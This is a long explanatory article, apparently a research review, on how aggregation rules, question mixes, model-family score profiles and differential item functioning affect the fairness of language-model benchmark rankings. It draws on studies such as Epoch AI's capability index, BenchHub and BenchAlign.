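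Under mean win rate, the developer has to find a single set of tasks that puts the model above every rival. Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This difficulty is weak protection, because benchmarks have few enough tasks that ordinary optimisation software can find the exact answer.

The team treated each listed model in turn as the one to promote. It used HELM's MMLU results for 22 models, and results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that was part of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The median number of tasks needed was:

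| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An invented case with 24 tasks helps to explain the difference between 13 and 22. Suppose a model scores 40 on every task, the leader averages 70, and training on a task raises the model's score there to 100. The model is 720 points behind in total and gains 60 from each task it trains on, so it needs 12 tasks to catch up. Now suppose that on each task the model beats half of its rivals and the leader beats 95%. The model is 24 × 45, or 1,080, percentage points behind in total win rate and gains only 50 from each task, so it needs 22. A perfect score can raise the mean score a lot, but it raises the mean win rate no more than narrowly beating the next-best model would.

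Models already near the top are a greater concern than the median model, because a developer is more likely to cheat with one of them. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer was enough to put three of the 22 models first under the mean, including the one that already led. Under mean win rate, no model except the existing leader could reach first place this way. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the mean, and about 0.5% under mean win rate.

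Part of the advantage disappears when the researchers adjust for how much room each model had to improve. On a scale where higher values mean more resistance to cheating, mean win rate scored 0.92 on BIG-Bench Hard and the arithmetic mean scored 0.81. Assuming a perfect score also makes cheating look easier than it is, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. The study measures how much cheating each rule would require and gives no evidence that any developer has cheated.

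### Which weakness to accept

Mean win rate is harder to raise by training on the test questions, but easier to influence by changing which models are compared. The second method may take much less effort, since a developer that cannot train on 22 of 24 tasks may have no trouble releasing several sizes of one model. How much this matters depends on who chooses the models. Stanford's researchers decided which models HELM would cover, while the Open LLM Leaderboard accepted submissions from the public. Its 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from 718 accounts, an average of about six per account.

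HELM's designers have used both mean win rate and mean score to rank models. They originally chose mean win rate because metrics with different scales are hard to average, according to Gordienko and colleagues. In 2025 they switched to mean score for the newer HELM Capabilities leaderboard, because win rates depended on the other models in the list and could change a lot after small changes in scores.

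Near-copies can also distort Elo ratings, a chess rating system that evaluators have used for language models. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings imply that A would beat C only about 63% of the time.

Some voting rules are designed to resist near-copies. Lanctot and colleagues list three (ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries) and favour maximal lotteries. If one model beats every other head to head, this rule always picks it. If the top models beat each other in a cycle, the rule gives each a probability of being chosen instead of naming a single winner.

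## Patterns in score tables across model families

Reweighting a set of benchmarks can reverse the ranking of two models only if each beats the other on at least one benchmark. For the choice of questions to favour a whole family, its models must therefore share strengths and weaknesses that other families lack. Several groups have looked for such profiles in tables of existing scores. They can cover thousands of models this way without running any, but they cannot control how developers trained the models or which benchmarks each model was tested on.

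### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a table of many columns with a few weighted sums. The table here has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After subtracting each benchmark's average, researchers calculate

z(m) = Σ vᵢ · xᵢ(m)

where xᵢ(m) is how far model m is above or below the average on benchmark i. The first component uses the weights vᵢ that make z vary as much as possible from model to model, under the rule that their squares add up to 1. The second component does the same for the variation that remains, so a model's position on one component is uncorrelated with its position on the other.

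Suppose the only two benchmarks are coding and maths, with equally spread scores and a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, which amounts to averaging them, and explains 90% of the variance. The second gives coding 0.71 and maths −0.71, so it measures how much better a model is at coding than at maths. It explains only 10% of the variance, but it determines which of two models with the same average ranks higher in an index that gives coding more weight than maths.

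### A component that picks out Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation's measure of general capability. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive and most are similar. The 12 largest range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A strong general factor produces this pattern.

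To judge the other components, Epoch compared their sizes with those from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What models do in it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
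| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting a ball's path from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The author at first read this pattern as strength in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and weakness in vision and perhaps maths. A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest positions were all Claude models (two versions of Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), and the five lowest were all OpenAI models (GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o). PCA uses no information about who made a model, so the grouping came from the scores alone. The pattern also doesn't simply separate old models from new ones, because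 GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5 both date from 2024.

The weights show how much the choice of benchmarks could affect an index. If two models score the same on the first component but one scores a unit higher on the second, that model's expected scores are about 0.37 units higher on average across the four agentic benchmarks and 0.30 lower across the other three. An index made only of the four agentic benchmarks would favour Claude, and one made only of the other three would favour GPT.

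Two steps in preparing the data could have affected this result. Many scores were missing, so Epoch estimated each one from the five models with the most similar results, giving closer models more weight. If the models closest to a Claude model are other Claude models, these estimates make the family look more uniform than it is. Epoch also merged each model's reasoning settings by keeping the highest scores. This shows the best a model can do, but it also gives models tested at more settings more chances to score high by luck.

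### How Epoch builds its index

The ECI assumes that a single dimension is enough to describe capability. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model's predicted score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the original method chose the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

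Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks, but a model needs results on only four. Models tested on several benchmarks link them. Suppose model Z has a capability of 140 and scores 60% on benchmark 1 and 40% on benchmark 2, and both slopes are 0.1. The formula gives benchmark difficulties of about 136 and 144. Model X, tested only on benchmark 1, scored 50% and gets a capability of 136. Model Y, with 50% on benchmark 2, gets 144.

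The same example shows how a family's profile can affect other families' scores. If Z's family is unusually good at benchmark 1, and Z would otherwise have scored 50%, the benchmark's difficulty should have been 140. Z's result makes the benchmark look easier, which lowers X's score by four points. The error shrinks as more families with different strengths link the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. Some of the benchmark scores used in the index come from developers' reports, which may include only flattering results. Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, but it is less able to correct for developers who optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively,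 in which case the index understates the lead of closed models. Epoch runs the index independently, but Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it.

### How closely benchmarks agree

A single scale makes sense if benchmarks rank models similarly, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between about 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as maths or coding) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The ECI's correlations with its benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but some agreement is inevitable because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

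If scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54, so the benchmarks would still put about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders.

The age range of the models probably inflates these correlations. One of the benchmarks, METR's time horizons, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. This year's models span a much narrower range, so benchmarks may agree less when someone is choosing between them. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

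*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between tasks of 0.66 across 45 models. The correlation fell to 0.09 after controlling for general ability, measured as each model's average on the remaining tasks. So among models of equal general ability, a good result on one of these tasks did little to predict the result on another, although the correlation was higher for related tasks (0.38) than for unrelated ones (0.07).

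### Six structures for 4,000 open models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six benchmarks. They had answers to individual items and could test different ideas about the abilities behind them. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which hidden abilities, or factors, affect which items, then check how well this reproduces the correlations between items. The team compared six structures on repeated samples of items:

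| Structure | Misfit to correlations | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

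Lower misfit is better. The last column is the chance that a structure rates a right answer as more likely than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The structure with the lowest misfit predicted held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it had fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which did well on both measures. It predicted held-out answers about as well as the structure with six unrelated abilities, so the argument for preferring it to that structure depends on the correlations.

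Under every structure, some pairs of items still tended to go right or wrong together after the team accounted for all the factors. The more flexible structures also fitted well when the team assigned items to benchmarks at random, so benchmark names explain only part of what items have in common. This dependence matters for test composition because two items that share a quirk behave partly like one item counted twice, and a model family that the quirk suits gains on both.

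The same training choice can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. Models set up to use a chat template, a standard layout for conversations, did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. They did worse on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, although the MuSR estimate was less stable. An index that includes IFEval may therefore favour a developer that trains heavily for instruction following, while one that replaces IFEval with MuSR may put that developer at a disadvantage.

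The team also divided the variation in scores among its possible sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, contributors for 8.6%, model architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning for 1.9%. The rest came from interactions among these sources and from unexplained variation. When the team took model size into account, the shares for contributors and architecture were closer, at 7.8% and 6.3%.

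A contributor is the source that submitted a model, grouped partly by whether the model was documented and still available. Many contributors upload modified versions of the same family's models, so the contributor figure is not a measure of family bias. The 8.6% also describes advantages that apply across all benchmarks, which changing the benchmark weights cannot remove. Composition matters when a contributor's advantage varies from one benchmark to another, and that interaction accounted for only 3.7%. The equivalent figure for architecture, which is closer to a family, was 2.9%. Differences of this size could still decide the order of models with nearly equal averages.

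Kendall's tau between the rankings by general factor and by leaderboard average was 0.66, so about 17% of model pairs changed order. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that the highest places are sensitive to noise. But some of the displaced models may really have been better at one kind of task, since the general factor leaves out specific strengths.

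### How many abilities the scores reflect

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the general factor may mainly reflect model size. Kearns (2025) argued for this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences each ability and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

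Kearns may have attributed too much of this to size. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that the curve was mostly responsible. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that did well for their size on one task still tended to do so on others. The structured model predicted unseen tasks with a lower average error than PCA (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

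The number and names of the factors depend partly on convention. Researchers can replace a set of abilities with blends of them without changing any predicted score, just as a model's coding and maths scores carry the same information as their average and their difference. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by giving each ability an anchor, a benchmark assumed to measure only that ability. They chose four abilities for 285 models and 12 benchmarks because adding more barely improved the fit. The anchors tested maths, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning.

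Cai and colleagues also gave each family its own profile. In their model, a model's abilities are

θ = α + βᵀx

where x describes its size and amount of training data, and α holds the family's strengths, meaning how much ability it gets from a given size and amount of data. If λ holds a benchmark's weights on the four abilities, the family's advantage on that benchmark is λᵀα, measured in log-odds. A family that is strong in maths and weak in instruction following would gain from a maths benchmark and lose from IFEval, even against a rival of the same size with the same amount of training. The estimates for individual families are uncertain, because the researchers counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families. That left 170 families with an average of 1.7 models each.

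A 2026 extension of Epoch's index uses four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question answering. It predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last. Because the statistical model already included families, its four abilities are not independent evidence that family profiles exist.

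### Family profiles in 2026

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They tested 13 models on BrainBench, which has 172 tasks in analysing recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Tasks that were hard for one model were usually hard for others in its family. Strong models from different families also tended to find the same tasks hard, but this overlap was weaker and more variable. Both patterns held whether models wrote their own analysis code or used a fixed set of tools. However, only Qwen and GPT had more than one model in the study, and the tasks all come from one specialised field.

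The contrast Epoch found for Claude has partly lasted. Epoch calculates separate indexes for maths and software engineering by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimating models' capabilities from the benchmarks in that field alone. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general index would predict. They did worse than predicted at maths, but the gap narrowed to within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

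This May 2026 comparison differs somewhat from the PCA. It leaves out vision, and the PCA's second component had its largest weights on office work and computer use, not software engineering benchmarks. A model can also get an index for a field from only two benchmarks, so small changes may be noise.

### One deep ability or many trained ones

Epoch offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" explanation, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on everything.

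Both explanations would produce similar score tables. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this explanation, though that training might improve other abilities too. However, scores come close to a single factor after researchers give every model the same fine-tuning, which favours the other explanation. The narrowing of Claude's maths gap fits either one, since Anthropic may have worked on maths directly or improved it through general progress.

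Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would distort the sample.

If one general ability determines performance on almost every test, a model family that leads on only one kind of test has probably gained from something else. If developers build abilities separately, uneven scores are normal, and the makers of an index have to decide which strengths to reward.

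### Why correlations cannot separate bias from ability

Suppose the score of model m, from family f, on benchmark b is

score = λ_b · g_m + a_fb + d_fb + noise

where g_m is the model's general ability and λ_b is how much the benchmark depends on it. The term a_fb is the family's extra skill at what the benchmark sets out to measure, and d_fb is what the family gains for other reasons, such as practice with the format. A table of scores contains information only about the sum a_fb + d_fb. If Claude models score six points more on office tasks than their general ability predicts, all six points could be skill, all six could be bias, or the two could be mixed in any proportion. Every split fits the table equally well.

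Adding more models from the same family makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not help separate it into its parts. Adding benchmarks helps with that only if researchers know which ones share a skill and which share a format, and even then they have to assume that the benchmarks differ in no other way.

A bias that affects every benchmark is even harder to detect. If all the tests are multiple choice and one family gains five points from the format on each, PCA will put much of that gain into the first component, and the family will appear to have more general ability. The tasks in Kearns's study all came from one collection with a similar format, so the study's factors could include such an effect. Neither a dominant general factor nor a family's distinct profile is therefore enough to establish whether a ranking is fair or biased. To find out, researchers have to change the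 questions, the format or the training and see whether the family keeps its lead.

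## Experiments that change the mix of questions

Changing the mix of questions needs less computation than the other experiments, because researchers can reuse answers that models have already given. They reweight the questions or draw new tests from the same pool. Since the answers stay the same, any change in the ranking comes from the new mix or from chance in drawing the questions. This shows how sensitive a ranking is to the mix, but not which mix is right.

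### Reweighting single benchmarks

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) changes the mix of questions in four benchmarks of inference, common sense and summarisation. It uses results from 8 to 14 models on each benchmark, mostly versions of GPT and Llama.

They first checked whether models' results on different questions were related. They shuffled each model's results among the questions, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between questions. Results on different questions were significantly more alike in the real data than in the shuffled data. This test is easy to pass, because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions would usually do so.

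The team then grouped questions on which the models had similar results. One version kept only one representative question from each group, and others weighted questions by their distance from the representative. Across all the team's reweighting methods, scores shifted by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. Some of these changes may be noise, since keeping only the representatives makes the test shorter.

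Ailem and colleagues also tried completely random weights. With 1,200 questions, such weights would typically move a score of 50% by about 1.4 percentage points, no more than a fresh sample of questions would move it. Much larger shifts require weights that favour a particular kind of question. The researchers argued that the right weights depend on the application, but they grouped the questions by statistical patterns, and the groups did not correspond to any application.

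### What is inside the benchmarks

Connecting weights to real uses requires labelled questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in 10 languages, mainly English and Korean. Each question has labels for its subject (six broad categories and 64 narrow ones), the skill it requires (knowledge, reasoning or value judgement) and whether it concerns a particular culture. A small Qwen model fine-tuned for the purpose assigned these labels, with an accuracy of 87.1% for subject, 96.7% for skill and 98.6% for cultural focus.

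The labels show that benchmarks of "general" ability differ greatly in content. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena (Arena's earlier name), but more than half of those in MMLU and in MixEval, a set of benchmark questions matched to real web queries. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, is 76.1% science and technology. A model family that scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU may therefore be weak in Korean, or just in technical subjects.

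A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to its subjects. About 65% of the English questions fell outside the subjects their benchmark's designers advertised. ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Some benchmarks also share questions. The team found 285 pairs of nearly identical English questions, including about 100 maths problems that appear in both GSM8K and ToolQA, so an index that includes both benchmarks counts those problems twice.

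### Which families gain from which subjects

BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions. Six of the models were from Qwen 3, three from Olmo 3, three from Mistral, two from Gemma 3 and one from Llama 3. In English, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions in the art and sports category.

The published accuracies show a clear family pattern in these reversals. Twenty of the 31 involve a Qwen model and a model from another family, and in all 20 the Qwen model is ahead in science and behind in art and sports. Qwen3-14B falls from fourth place to twelfth, while Mistral Small rises from tenth to second. These are the English accuracies (%) of six of the models:

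| Model | Science | Art and sports | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.0 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 63.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 76.6 | 53.5 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.0 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.4 | 54.1 | 72.7 | 56.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 71.4 | 61.1 | 73.8 | 53.2 |

A larger share of science or reasoning questions favours Qwen, and a larger share of factual recall questions favours Mistral and Llama. On a test with only knowledge and reasoning questions, Mistral Small would beat Qwen3-32B if knowledge questions made up more than about 81% of the test.

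The 20 reversals are not independent of one another, because the Qwen models share much of their training. It is also unclear whether they reflect skill in science or practice with that kind of question. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the reversals. When the team deliberately mislabelled 30% of the questions at random, the share of reversed pairs fell to 15.6%, so existing labelling errors probably hide some reversals.

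### Realistic mixes change less

Nobody builds a general index entirely from art and sports questions. For a more realistic comparison, the team built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways, with 100 simulations:

- drawing questions at random
- sampling by subject category
- copying MixEval's mix of subjects
- copying Chatbot Arena's mix of subjects

A model's accuracy varied across the four schemes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The effect on rankings is smaller than these ranges suggest, because a harder mix lowers every model's score. In the published English averages, any two schemes ranked at most six of the 105 model pairs in opposite orders.

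Two Qwen models ranked first and second in English under all four schemes, though they swapped places under the Chatbot Arena mix. Third place went to Qwen3-32B under the first two schemes, to Llama 3 70B under MixEval's mix and to Olmo 3.1 32B under Chatbot Arena's. The third-placed model led the fourth by less than one point each time. So for these models, a realistic change of mix changed the order of nearly tied models from different families, but not which family came first.

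Switching languages moved some models further in the rankings. With random sampling, Olmo 3.1 32B came fifth in English and tenth in Korean, while Qwen models took the top four places in Korean. The Korean questions come mostly from different benchmarks, so this comparison changes both the language and the content.

The harness affected one Korean result even more. Gemma 3 4B rarely put its answers in the required format, and the scoring program at first failed to read 98% of its Korean replies. An improved program reduced that share to about 1%. The rest of the Korean ranking hardly changed.

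A varied mix offers some protection against contamination. The team fine-tuned a small open model, OLMoE, on 2,000 test questions from the MATH benchmark. The model then scored 84% on MATH and came first of five models, but it scored 22% and came fourth on a mix of nine maths benchmarks.

### Redrawing whole subjects

Other results also suggest that models' scores rise and fall together when the subjects change. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compares two ways of resampling a composite score that includes MMLU. The median correlation between the composite scores of similarly scoring models was 0.459 when the researchers redrew individual questions and 0.921 when they redrew whole MMLU subjects. A draw with many difficult subjects lowers both models' scores, so their order changes less than the size of the shift would suggest.

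Grouping questions can still change how many models appear to be tied for first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems drawn from several code repositories. When the researchers resampled problems independently, 13 models tied for first. Keeping each repository's share fixed barely changed the number, to 12, but allowing for effects shared by all the problems in a repository reduced it to four.

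### Shortened tests and new families

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers often look for a small subset of questions that gives nearly the same scores. This also changes the mix of questions and could make comparisons with new model families unfair. Researchers choose the subset using models they have already tested, and a new family may respond to the questions differently.

*Anchor Points* (2023) presents an early method that groups questions on which known models have similar results, then tests new models on one question from each group. If nearly every known model gets questions 1 and 2 either both right or both wrong, a new model has to answer only one of them. The method predicted new models' answers well on average, but the patterns did not hold for some unusual models.

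In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on HellaSwag. They chose representative questions using one set of models, then looked at how a second set responded. The average distance between a question and its representative rose from 10.09 to 12.48, so the chosen questions represented the rest of the benchmark less well.

One solution is to give each new model its own subset of questions. Every model first answers the same 10 questions. The method then finds the previously tested models with the most similar answers and uses their results to choose 10 to 30 more questions, so competing models take partly different tests. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy by 31.4% compared with the best fixed subsets. Even with 40 questions per model, Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings was only 0.618 on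 Winogrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, which means about 19% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

New questions cause fewer problems than new models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that subsets chosen from a whole benchmark compared models almost as well on new questions as on the original ones. Subsets chosen separately for each subtask did slightly worse.

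*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers chose questions using the weaker models on a leaderboard and then evaluated the top 30%. Choosing a tenth of the questions at random gave better results than every sophisticated method except one, which performed about as well.

These studies split models at random or by strength. A random split can put models from the same family on both sides, so the new models may closely resemble those used to choose the questions. A direct test of fairness would leave out a whole family while choosing the questions, then check whether the subset gives that family scores that are too low or too high. Until someone does this, random subsets seem safer for comparing an unfamiliar family with known ones. They are noisy, but their errors don't depend on how closely a model resembles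 earlier ones.

### Predicting the scores of tests nobody ran

Another way to save money is to run a few whole benchmarks and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

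x̂(m, b) = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + uₘ · v_b

where x̄ is the overall average, x̄ₘ is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's. The last term combines two numbers for the model with two for the benchmark. Apart from its average, everything distinctive about a model has to fit into its two numbers. If a new family had an unusual strength that followed neither pattern, BenchPress would miss it.

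Five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) were enough to recover the known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the five using the same table and counted their known scores as perfect predictions. A stricter test covered 27 models and used only data from models released before each one. With five randomly chosen scores known, the median error was 4.83 points.

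Such errors matter most when models are close. When half of each model's scores were hidden, BenchPress preserved the order of 83.8% of model pairs on a typical benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. Predicted scores can't reliably rank models that are nearly tied, and they also misorder some pairs with larger gaps.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether BenchPress's predictions depend on having scores from related models. For each model, they removed all other models from the same developer and predicted its scores again. The change in error was not significant at their threshold of 0.01, although one of the two measures came very close (p = 0.011). Removing models with very similar scores, whoever made them, made predictions significantly worse.

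A new family that behaves like existing ones should therefore get reasonable predictions, but the researchers acknowledge that BenchPress is unreliable for a model without close neighbours. Their test measured only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether predictions for some families are consistently too high or too low.

### Learning weights from preferences

Instead of choosing weights by hand, researchers can try to learn them from what users prefer. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, developed a method called BenchAlign that gives every question its own weight. If xᵢq is model i's result on question q, its score is

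sᵢ = Σ w_q · xᵢq

BenchAlign chooses the weights that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

over all pairs in which users prefer model i to model j. A pair adds a lot to this total if j scores well above i, and almost nothing if i is far ahead.

The team used results from 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. It had no user rankings of these models, so it simulated the rankings with reward models, which are trained to predict ratings of answers. The reward models scored each model's replies to the questions in IFEval, which the team had left out of the questions to be weighted.

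To see whether the weights would work for new models, the team learned them from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. With one reward model for helpfulness, the learned weights put 76.5% of pairs in the preferred order, compared with 60.5% for equal weights and 67.8% for the single task that best matched the preferences.

The unweighted benchmark agreed with the first reward model for helpfulness 47.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and with a different one 63.7% of the time, although both were meant to measure the same quality. The learned weights therefore depend on which reward model is used, and if that model gives higher scores to one family's writing style, the weights may favour that family too.

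BenchAlign has thousands of adjustable weights, so it could partly learn which questions identify a favoured family. The test on larger models doesn't rule this out, because the researchers separated models by size and members of one family could appear on both sides of the split. Leaving out entire families would be a better check.

BenchAlign also needs a lot of data, and it worked best with about 5,000 questions and 1,000 models. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the team could tell which 20 only afterwards. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who already has a reliable preference ranking may not need a new benchmark.

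### Matching the mix to a declared use

Weights based on a particular use have a meaning that the weights in a general index lack. If a share p_c of the work is of type c, and a model gets a share a_c of such questions right, then Σ p_c · a_c estimates how often the model will be right in that work. This works only if the shares are roughly correct and the test questions resemble the work.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tailors the mix of questions to five imaginary products. The mix for a maths tutor for Korean students gives 60% of the weight to maths and statistics, 10% to education and 30% to questions specific to Korea. Every tailored mix changed the top five models compared with a general mix. The intended use sometimes changed which model came first, but that model came from the Qwen family in all five cases.

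However, the result can depend on which questions the evaluator chooses to represent a use. For a legal chatbot, the team gave equal weight to law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers, and the last two groups did not have to be about law. On this mix, Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, and Llama 3 70B scored 60.7%. On the law questions alone, Llama 3 70B came first with 67.7%, and Qwen3-30B scored 63.8%. An evaluator could call either set a legal benchmark, although they favour different model families.

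This freedom makes it easy to choose a mix that produces a desired winner, and the BenchHub team warns against this misuse. Evaluators can set the weights in advance and also report how much the weights would have to change for another family to take the lead.

Two law questions may carry the same subject labels even though one is unusually easy for a particular model family. Finding such questions requires comparing families' answers item by item. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses differential item functioning (DIF) instead of subject labels to guide the choice of questions.

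## Questions that favour a family at equal ability

Makers of school tests also have to find questions that are unusually easy for one group, so they compare how students of similar ability from different groups do on each question. Holland and Thayer (1986) described an early statistical test of this kind in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

A raw gap between two groups is not enough to show DIF. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs describes a 31-question maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 8, 54.6% of the males and 47.0% of the females answered correctly, but the difference that remained among students with similar total scores could have been due to chance. On question 20, the figures were 27.8% and 16.4%, and a clear gap remained after matching students by total score. Question 20 therefore shows DIF, but the evidence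 for question 8 is too weak to tell whether it does.

### Separating ability from family

For language models, researchers first estimate each model's ability from its answers, without using any information about its family. They then fit a logistic model with a term for every combination of item and family:

log(P / (1 − P)) = η_im + b_i + δ_if

Here P is the chance that model m, from family f, answers item i correctly, η_im is what the model's estimated abilities contribute on that item, b_i is how easy the item is for models in general, and δ_if is the family's extra advantage or disadvantage. The family terms for an item add up to zero, so a positive term means the item is easier for that family than for an average family of equal ability. The gap between an item's largest and smallest family terms measures how strongly the item separates families, and items with a small gap are low-DIF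 items.

The terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose two models have equal ability, and an item gives one model's family an advantage of 0.5 logits over the other's. If the second model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the first has a chance of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62.2%

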